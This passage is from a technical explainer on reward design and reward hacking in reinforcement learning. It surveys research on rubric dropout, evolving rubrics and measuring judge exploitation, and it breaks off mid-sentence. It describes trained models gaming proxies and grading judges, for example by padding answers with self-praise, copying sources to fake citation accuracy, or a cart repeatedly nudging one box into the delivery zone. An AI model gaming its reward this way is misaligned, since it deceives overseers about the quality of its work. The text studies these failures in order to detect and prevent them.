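Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the *Ladder* for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit many versions and see their scores on hidden data. The Ladder reports a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the operators' best reward yields an accurately known 72 deliveries, and they set the step at 6. A design that scores 75 is reported as 72, so the operators can't pursue a difference that may be noise. A design that scores 80 is reported as 78.

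With a standard error of 2, the chance that at least one of 24 designs no better than the first will pass this step is about 3%. However, small improvements usually fail to pass too. A design that is truly 3 deliveries better has only a 7% chance of passing.

The *reusable holdout*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, uses two sets of data. The designers can study the first freely, but can consult the second only through an algorithm. When they ask about a design, the algorithm compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it returns the score from the first set, which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, the design has probably overfitted to the first set, and the algorithm returns the score from the second with random noise added. Noise in the threshold makes the comparison harder to exploit. The algorithm allows only a limited number of these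 corrections, so the second set remains usable longest when the designers rarely overfit.

Both methods protect against fitting the noise in a particular sample, but not against flaws in the metric itself, such as the bumper sensor's blind corner.

### Checking a reward before training on it

Designers can reject some rewards without training anything. They collect examples of behaviour, ask someone who knows the task to rank them, and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* calls its version of this check the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It is Kendall's tau between the person's ranking and the reward's:

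$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's.

The operators could apply this to their three known policies. They prefer steady to slow, and slow to fast. A contact penalty of 0.2 ranks fast first, then steady, then slow, which matches their preference on one pair out of three and scores (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. A penalty of 3 puts slow ahead of steady and scores 0.33. A penalty of 1 matches all three pairs and scores 1, so the operators could have rejected the other two penalties in a few minutes.

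Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if all the examples start from the same state or the same mix of states. The coefficient therefore measures which behavior the reward favors, but not how much this kind of shaping helps the cart learn. This is its main limitation, because the plain metric would get a perfect score even if the cart could never learn from it.

This simple check would have caught serious mistakes in published work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calculated the total that nine published rewards would give a car that crashed halfway through its journey and a car that stayed parked. Seven gave the crashed car the higher total. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would score it lower than a parked car. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old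 driver, although one of the rewards was for a racing game.

Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps people. In the first, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. They picked the reward that trained better policies in 65% of choices without the coefficient and in 93% to 95% with it. This was an easy test because the same task score was used to produce the "expert" ranking and to judge which policies were better.

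The second study used real judgements. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained with the rewards of the six participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The standard errors were about 20 percentage points in each group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

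The participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, and each change could fit the reward more closely to those 148 choices. The coefficient had itself become a target. A team that uses it this way should hold back some of the ranked pairs until the end. It should also choose varied examples, because a reward can rank every known behaviour correctly and still favour one that no one has seen yet. For example, a cart trained on a reward that counts deliveries might learn to park across the loading bay and nudge the same box in and out of the delivery zone, a behaviour nobody would have thought to rank.

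## Changing the evaluation metric during design or training

The previous section assumed that the evaluation metric stays the same while designers search for a better reward. In practice a team may replace the metric between design rounds, update the reward while a policy is still training, or deliberately randomize the reward. People call all three "changing the metric", but they affect optimization differently. Replacing the metric gives the designers a new target, while updating the reward gives the learning algorithm a new target partway through a run. Randomizing the reward leaves the average target much the same but makes each update noisier.

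### Replacing a metric between rounds

Suppose the cart's operators have tried three reward designs, using the bumper sensor's count to guide each revision. They then see from camera footage how often the cart hits things with its blind corner, so they fit a sensor there and retest the saved policies.

| Design | Contacts per shift, old count | Contacts per shift, new count |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 27 |
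| Second | 22 | 31 |
| Third | 20 | 36 |

Each design scored better than the one before on the old count but worse on the new one. The operators had been selecting carts that drove with the blind corner in front. The third design still reflects those choices, even with the new sensor, so the operators would probably do better to start again from the first design than to keep adjusting the third.

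Without the retest, they would also misjudge the next design. A fourth cart with 25 contacts on the new count would look worse than the third cart, whose old score was 20, even though the fourth is the best of the four. The limit of 25 may also need to change. It still applies if the operators meant 25 real contacts, but the new count needs a new limit if they chose 25 because good carts scored about that on the old sensor.

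The clearest reason to replace a metric is that it has a known exploit. It is also reasonable to replace a metric that counts harmless events, such as brushes against a rubber bumper, or one that every policy now passes easily. A metric may also need replacing because the task has changed, for instance if the warehouse starts to store glass. People often look for a reason to replace a metric after their favourite design fails, but that failure is not itself a good reason.

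David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects in the first section, discusses how institutions should design metrics in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023). He observes that even good metrics tend to go wrong as systems and behaviour change. He recommends setting in advance a date or interval for routine reviews and the events that would trigger an earlier one. A team that reviews its metric only after disappointing results will mostly find the errors that made its results look worse. Manheim also warns that a new data source may be hard to game at first but can fail in less obvious ways than the old one.

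### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Suppose a revised reward has no effect at all, and the operators compare the old and new carts on five independent metrics. If each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^5=0.226$$

or about 23%. With ten metrics it is 40%. Metrics from the same shifts are usually correlated, which tends to lower these figures, but the team still can't treat its favourite result as if it had planned to use that metric all along. Requiring each of the five to meet a 1% standard would bring the combined chance back to about 5%. Naming one metric in advance is simpler. This problem adds to the luck involved in picking the best of many designs, which exists even if the metric never changes.

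A team that does need to replace a metric can limit the damage with four steps:

1. Write down the reason before working out which designs the change favours.
2. Give the new metric a version number that covers its code, sensors or judge, threshold and test conditions, and report every score with its version.
3. Rescore the earlier systems that still matter.
4. Keep at least one other metric unchanged throughout.

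Rescoring is easy if the team has kept the right records. To stop counting light brushes, the operators can recalculate old totals from the recorded forces. The corner sensor produced no data on earlier shifts, so the operators have to run the saved policies again. A team can score a language model's old answers with a new judge, but the old judge may no longer be available to score new answers. If the judge is a commercial model, an update by its supplier can change the metric without the team deciding to change it.

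The unchanged metric shows whether the system improved across the switch. For the cart, this could be the warehouse's records of damaged goods.

### Changing the reward during a run

Changing the reward during training makes the learner's value estimates out of date. Suppose the operators raise the contact penalty from 1 point to 2 halfway through a run, when the cart is following the steady policy of 72 deliveries and 24 contacts per shift. The true value of a shift falls from 48 points to 24, but the learner's estimate is still 48. If the algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline, an ordinary shift now scores 24 points below it, so the algorithm may at first discourage everything the cart did, including its good steering.

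The operators can avoid much of this by keeping separate estimates for deliveries and contacts. After the change, they only have to combine the two estimates, 72 and 24, using the new penalty. GRPO avoids the problem because it keeps no long-term value estimates.

Stored experience also goes out of date when the reward changes, as it does with changing potentials. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the off-policy algorithm SAC learns efficiently because it reuses past experience, but that this reuse also makes it cope badly with a changing reward. *PEBBLE* (2021) learns a reward model from human feedback while the policy trains, and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience each time the model changes. This stabilized learning and greatly improved performance.

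*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested skipping this step. Its method first stores poor-quality behaviour with a reward of zero. On a simulated walking task, performance was worse when those zeros were kept than when the latest reward model's scores replaced them. Recalculation works only if the stored data contains the information required to compute the new reward, and the cart's old data has no readings from the blind corner.

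An on-policy algorithm avoids old data by collecting new experience for each update. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used policy-gradient methods partly for this reason, although *PEBBLE* notes that these methods need more experience and therefore use human feedback less efficiently. The 2017 paper also warns that one of them, TRPO, may explore too little when the reward changes. By then, the policy may have almost stopped trying the behaviour that the new reward favours.

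The moving thresholds described earlier are a mild case of a changing reward, because the team still measures the same thing. Recent work on language models goes further by rewriting the grading criteria as the model learns.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer, such as "gives the typical age range" or "is well organized". A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets. Developers use rubrics as rewards for tasks without a single correct answer, but nobody can foresee every flaw that training will produce. For instance, a model may learn to write "The following advice is the most relevant", which often leads the judge to grade the advice as relevant.

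In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add rubric criteria during training. At each step, they pair eight of the current model's answers to a prompt with eight answers from an earlier version. Another language model lists differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. They remove duplicates and add the remaining criteria, about eight, to the human-written ones before updating the model.

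They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored it on new prompts using only human-written criteria, so the evaluation stayed the same when the reward changed. Compared with training on human-written rubrics alone, the updated rubrics raised the score from 61.0% to 63.2% on general prompts and from 39.2% to 41.5% on expert science and maths prompts. But adding criteria drawn from single answers by the starting model gave 62.9% and 40.9%, so most of the gain may have come from having more criteria, and little from updating them as the model changed.

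The updated rubrics had a clearer advantage on AlpacaEval, a public test that compares two models' answers. The win rate was 46.4% with human-written rubrics, 48.1% with the criteria from single answers and 55.0% with updated rubrics. After correcting for answer length, the rates were 28.0%, 29.4% and 30.4%, which suggests that longer answers explain some of the difference.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. They scored the reports for each prompt on some permanent criteria, based on an initial search, and on others that changed at every training step. The changing criteria rewarded useful information that the model had newly found and penalized tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. Removing the changing criteria lowered average scores on external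 benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. A higher training reward did not always mean a higher benchmark score, which is to be expected when the rubric changes, because a score of 80% may mean different things early and late in training.

Shao and colleagues keep the list short by dropping any changing criterion on which all the answers to a prompt score the same, and keeping those on which scores vary most. Once the model stops copying, all its answers score the same on a penalty for copying, so the penalty is dropped, and copying could return until a new criterion penalizes it. A team could avoid this cycle by making penalties for known exploits permanent.

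Researchers disagree about how often to update a rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues for updating it at every training step, because a fixed rubric may be so strict at first that every answer scores badly, and updating it only once per pass through the data is too slow to keep up with the model. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a model to predict court judgments, keeps its criteria and weights fixed during each policy update so that the grading stays consistent. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches between improving the policy and improving the rubric depending on how informative the current reward is.

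*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) suggests that fresh data matters at least as much as frequent updates. The researchers trained their rubric-writing model a second time, using answers from either the current policy or the original one. The current policy's answers helped more, and further training on the original policy's answers could make the rubric writer worse. *ARCO* (2026) uses only the task's final outcome as the reward for the first few passes, so that the evaluator can catch up before its scores affect the policy. It also keeps the evaluator's wording close to its starting point, because a model trained to write rubrics could otherwise improve its own training score with meaningless text.

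### Leaving out criteria at random

Random variation can make a fixed rubric harder to exploit without any new criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, start from the usual score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and the judge's verdict $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

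At each training step they drop a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, always keeping at least three. If $S$ is the set of criteria they keep, the reward becomes

$$R_S=\frac{\sum_{k\in S} w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k\in S} w_k}$$

The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so dropout needs no extra calls and the full score can still be logged. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

The training code grades all the answers in a GRPO group on the same selection of criteria, or *mask*. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, answer A meets the first three, and answer B meets the last two. With separate masks, the code might grade A on criteria 1 and 4 and B on criteria 3 and 4. B would then score 1 and A would score 0.5, because B got the easier criteria. With a shared mask, B can still win on some steps, but A scores higher on average.

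The shared mask also makes the denominator identical for every answer in the group, so it cancels when GRPO standardizes the rewards. What matters is how far each answer's verdicts differ from the group's average. Multiplying this difference by the criterion's weight gives $c_{ik}$, the number of points by which answer $i$ leads or trails its group on criterion $k$. Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the answer's advantage with the full rubric is the sum of these points, $a_i=\sum_k c_{ik}$. Under dropout it is $a_i(S)$, the sum over the kept criteria only. If each criterion survives independently with probability $1-f$, then

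$$\text{mean of } a_i(S)=(1-f)\,a_i,\qquad \text{variance of } a_i(S)=f(1-f)\sum_k c_{ik}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every advantage by the same factor and changes nothing else.

However, the variance differs between answers. Suppose one answer leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of five. With half the criteria dropped, both have an average advantage of 2.5. But the first answer's advantage is always either 0 or 5, so its standard deviation is 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the second. Dropout may therefore slow broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion.

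Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The average push towards a trick is as strong as before relative to everything else, and noise tends to cancel out over many prompts. The equations also leave out the division by the standard deviation, which depends on the mask.

### What two judges found

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps they tested the models on prompts outside the training data, using physician-written rubrics from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and the ResearchQA benchmark for science. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much and never influenced the training.

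Without dropout, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter medical model rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that changed with answer style could.

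The table gives reference scores. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test and model size | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
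| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the late score by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. The peak scores differed much less, by 0.3 and 2.3 points. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than the average late checkpoint from the dropout run, by about 1 point on medicine and 10 on science. In every row of the table, the peak without dropout is higher than both late scores with dropout.

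But finding the peak requires an independent judge, because the reward on the training prompts was around 98% late in the medical run and showed no sign of trouble. Choosing a checkpoint by its reference score also turns that score into a selection metric. Dropout is more useful to a team that can't run regular independent checks, or that wants some protection in case it stops too late. The team still needs to stop training in time, because the science model with 50% dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak. The dropout runs stayed ahead in a longer test of two full passes through the data, which is some evidence that dropout does more than delay the same decline.

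The size of the benefit is uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. In the one setting with a repeat, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout had a late score of 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.0-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter medical model, and the lower score is about the same as the score without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger. Yang and colleagues also compared dropout rates from 20% to 60% on the largest medical model. The best was 50%, and only 60% did worse than no dropout, but differences of a point or two between single runs are too small to show which rate is best.

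The answers themselves are better evidence of a real change. Late in training, the model without dropout mostly wrote templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. Dropout produced the largest gains on criteria that require specific content, such as adapting medical advice to the patient's situation or comparing research findings. A length penalty might have prevented some of the decline too, but the experiments didn't test one.

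Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, using their own variant of an existing method. Late in training, the medical score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for plain training. They suggest that reweighting concentrates pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. If so, that would be a concern for Shao and colleagues' way of choosing criteria, although their system also generates new penalties when it detects a trick. The evidence against reweighting again comes from a single run.

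### Dropping near-duplicates together

Many rubrics include the same requirement several times. One medical rubric about a childhood elbow injury has three criteria that each reward stating that the injury becomes rare after a certain age. If dropout removes one of these criteria, the other two still reward the same statement.

Independent 50% dropout removes all three criteria together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), or 10% if the method drops exactly 8 of 16 criteria. *Block Dropout*, a version of the method that treats the three as a unit, removes them together 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues form the blocks before training, using a text-similarity model to compare the criteria's wording. Because the criteria overlap so much, dropping half of them independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward between answers. Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping blocks removes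 about 30%.

Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of test and model size. The largest difference, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, is doubtful because it comes from the later of two runs for each method, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropout 23.1%. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored higher, with 26.2% against 25.1%.

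### Secret and randomized metrics

Dropout resembles the older idea of hiding metrics from employees. Manheim argues that employees can't game a metric they don't know, and that they will work towards the goal instead if they understand it. Random weights have a similar effect, because the effort of gaming a measure may not be worthwhile if the measure counts only half the time.

Neither argument fully applies to reinforcement learning. A cart can't rely on an understanding of the operators' goal, so a secret metric can't guide its training and can only serve as a check. Random weights don't prevent exploits by a learner that maximizes average reward, because it would have trained on that average anyway. If all the criteria have equal weight and dropout always removes the same number of them, an answer's average masked score equals its full score. A perfect learner would find the same exploits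 with or without dropout, so any protection has to come from how imperfect learners respond to noise.

Dropping some reward terms more often than others changes the target. Suppose the cart always earns 1 point per delivery, but the 1-point contact penalty applies in only a random half of its updates. The average penalty is then 0.5, barely above the 0.47 needed to make the steady policy better than the fast one. At 60% dropout it would be 0.4, and the cart would learn the fast policy. At 50% dropout, the operators could keep the average at 1 by raising the penalty to 2 points, but it would be simpler to apply a safety penalty in every update.

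Manheim also warns that adding measures helps little if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. This limits rubric dropout too, because a judge that gives credit for self-praise on every criterion will still do so when only half of them are used. Random checks with a different instrument don't have this weakness, so the operators could review camera footage from a few randomly chosen shifts.

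People gradually infer a secret metric from the rewards they receive, so Manheim suggests using it once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam questions. Secret and random metrics can also seem unfair to people, such as suppliers competing for the warehouse's contract, though this isn't a concern for the cart.

Manheim also discusses guarding against gaming by choosing the metric after the work is finished. This conflicts with the advice to name the metric in advance, because whoever chooses can pick the one that suits them. He proposes limiting the choice to parts of a list fixed beforehand, having someone uninvolved choose, or announcing a random procedure in advance. The operators could publish five acceptable metrics before training and draw one at random afterwards. Nobody could then tune a cart to that metric alone, and a worthless change would have a 5% chance of passing, instead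 of 23% if they could choose among the five afterwards.

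## Detecting when training reward and quality part

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, dropping rubric criteria at random reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, so a team still has to notice when the reward keeps rising but the work no longer improves. There is good theoretical reason to expect this to happen, because very few proxies are safe to optimize without limit.

### Why almost every proxy can fail

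Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. They prove that hardly any proxy meets this standard when policies can choose actions at random. In that setting, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal.

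The warehouse cart shows why. Suppose a contact really does 1.2 points of harm, but the training reward deducts only 1.

| Policy | Deliveries | Contacts | Training reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 18 | 42 | 38.4 |
| Steady | 72 | 24 | 48 | 43.2 |
| Fast | 80 | 41 | 39 | 30.8 |
| Steady or fast, chosen by coin toss each shift | 76 | 32.5 | 43.5 | 37.0 |

Both columns rank the three original policies in the same order, but switching from the slow policy to the coin toss raises the training reward by 1.5 points and lowers the true value by 1.4. A mixture's return is the weighted average of its policies' returns, so even a small difference in the contact penalty makes the two rewards rank some mixtures differently. If the cart could only choose from a short list of policies, the two rewards might never conflict. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable pairs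 of rewards always exist for finite sets of policies.

This standard is very strict. The steady policy is best under both rewards in the table, so a good learning algorithm would do no harm here. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more lenient definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward relative to a reference policy, such as the model before training, is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. A team can test for something close to this by comparing the trained model with the original, though a model could lose most of the gains it made earlier in training and still pass.

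### How more optimization turns a gain into a loss

These definitions don't explain why quality so often rises before it falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

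The expected return is then $\eta^\pi\cdot R$, the sum of each frequency times its reward. The possible occupancy measures form a solid shape with flat faces, and $R$ points in the direction in which the return increases fastest.

A two-dimensional version can be drawn as a map. The proxy increases fastest to the north, and the true reward increases fastest 60° east of north. Training starts away from any boundary and moves north, gaining 1 point of proxy and 0.5 points of true reward per metre. It then reaches the boundary of what any policy can achieve. The boundary runs 20° north of west, so following it in that direction still gains 0.34 points of proxy per metre, but the true reward now falls by 0.64 points per metre.

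In higher dimensions, training meets many such walls, and each one forces a turn that may lower the true reward. The proxy reward also rises more slowly per unit of distance as training goes on, because steepest ascent takes the most rewarding directions first. Late training is therefore riskier than early training.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. It requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step satisfies

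$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

Here $J_1$ is the proxy return, and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction after removing any part that no policy can affect. The left side is the proxy gained per metre. On the map, $\theta$ is 60° and the right side is 0.87. Training therefore continues north, where the proxy gain is 1 per metre, and stops at the wall, where it would be 0.34.

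The rule is pessimistic. If the true reward had pointed 60° west of north instead, following the wall would have gained 0.98 points of true reward per metre, but the rule would still have stopped, because the proxy alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The experiments used small artificial problems, such as grids, cliffs and random networks of up to 512 states, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That figure depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, so it doesn't predict how often the decline would occur in real projects. The stopping rule prevented the decline every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Because of this loss, the rule mainly suits projects where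 a decline would be much worse than a mediocre policy.

### A proxy that only looks close

Knowing $\theta$ is the harder problem. If a proxy's return were within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for every policy, optimizing the proxy could lose at most $2\varepsilon$ of true return, because the proxy's return could be at most $\varepsilon$ too high for the selected policy and at most $\varepsilon$ too low for the best policy. Serious failures therefore involve proxies that are accurate on familiar behaviour and badly wrong on behaviour that optimization reaches later.

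For example, the untrained cart hits things with all four corners about equally, so a bumper sensor with one blind corner misses roughly a quarter of the contacts and otherwise tracks them well. An angle estimated from those shifts would be small, but it would no longer apply once the cart had learned to hit things mainly with the blind corner.

This objection doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem's angle covers all states and actions, including those the untrained cart rarely visits, so the correct angle for the cart would be large. But a team estimates the angle from the behaviour it has seen, and if the estimate is too low, the final policy may be as bad as one trained without a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest alternating between training and gathering more information about the true reward. In practice, this means measuring quality again on the current policy's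 behaviour, which is the basis of every monitoring method in the rest of this section.

### Where the curve turns

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall for language models in 2022. They plotted the score from their "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, against the distance $d$ between the trained model and the original. This distance is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models distribute probability over answers. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

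$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and the original model scores zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The gold score at the turning point is $\beta d^*$. Writing $x=d/d^*$ for the distance relative to the turning point, the formula simplifies to

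$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)}=x\,(1-\log x)$$

The curve is fairly flat near the top. A model that stops at 80% of the best distance keeps 98% of the maximum gain, and one that goes 50% past it keeps 89%. At twice the best distance the model keeps 61%, and at 2.72 times it has lost the entire gain. In these experiments $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so stopping a little early or late loses very little of the gain, but training for twice as long as is best loses a lot of it. The formula is only an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails near $d = 0$.

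Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the trained model mattered less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

These curves came from GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has tested whether a team can predict the loss in quality before training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true reward for the others. They compared each reward model's accuracy on a fixed test with the quality of the policy it produced. The rank correlation was 0.75 when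 the reward model was used only to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it was used for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality. Testing with more answers per prompt improved the predictions, but teams still need to check quality during training, even when a reward model scores well beforehand.

### One judge for training, three for checking

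Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues report the most detailed measurements so far in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge graded the answers for the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation, so any gap between the scores came from the judges.

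They ran the experiment with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To measure what the model was learning from each judge's mistakes, they defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and asked what share of them the panel rejected:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

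Here $w_{ik}$ is the rubric weight of criterion $k$ on prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the training judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%. Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound because it excludes any credit that even one panel member accepts.

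| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92% | Stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of what the model had newly learned to get credit for was wrong, according to the panel. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

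The exploitation rate can rise even if the model isn't learning to exploit anything. Suppose the judge's random errors produce 40 false new credits at every check, while real improvements fall from 60 to 20 as the model runs out of easy gains. The rate would rise from 40% to 67%. But random errors come and go, so they would not keep pushing the training reward up. The rate is convincing evidence of exploitation here because the training reward and the panel's score also diverged.

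The HealthBench medical benchmark gives an outside check. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers to 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.277 |
| Strong judge | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, based on the paper's figures (the paper reports a quarter). With the strong judge, it rose until about step 350 and then held steady.

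Mahmoud and colleagues also classified over 53,000 false credits. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted only part of a criterion with several parts, such as two examples when three were required. In 35%, it had credited something only implied in the answer, or a recommendation without the required reason. In 29%, it had accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. So the model being trained seems to have triggered the same kinds of error more often, rather than new kinds.

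The panel is also an imperfect measure of quality. Its unanimous rejections matched human experts' verdicts about as well as experts match each other, but this was measured on a different set of answers. Each setting had only one training run, so it's unclear how much the curves would vary between runs.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A stronger judge can't correct a rubric with the wrong criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-judge panel compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

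The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall rating fell by 1.02, and their average length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model trained on such a rubric earns more reward by adding material, and each extra claim may be false. The evidence for this is correlational, since nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric.

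The judges' instructions may also have exaggerated the reversal. The rubric-free judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, which is reasonable for medicine but favours the original model's shorter answers. Human readers might have been more forgiving of errors.

The HealthBench scores did not reveal this problem. They rose in the run with the strong judge because HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, and about three-quarters of its weight rewards answers for including content. When judges compared the two models' HealthBench answers without the rubrics, a small majority preferred the original. So a separate benchmark is a weak check if it uses the same principle as the reward.

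### A stopping signal from the model itself

Running three expensive judges at every check may be too costly. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

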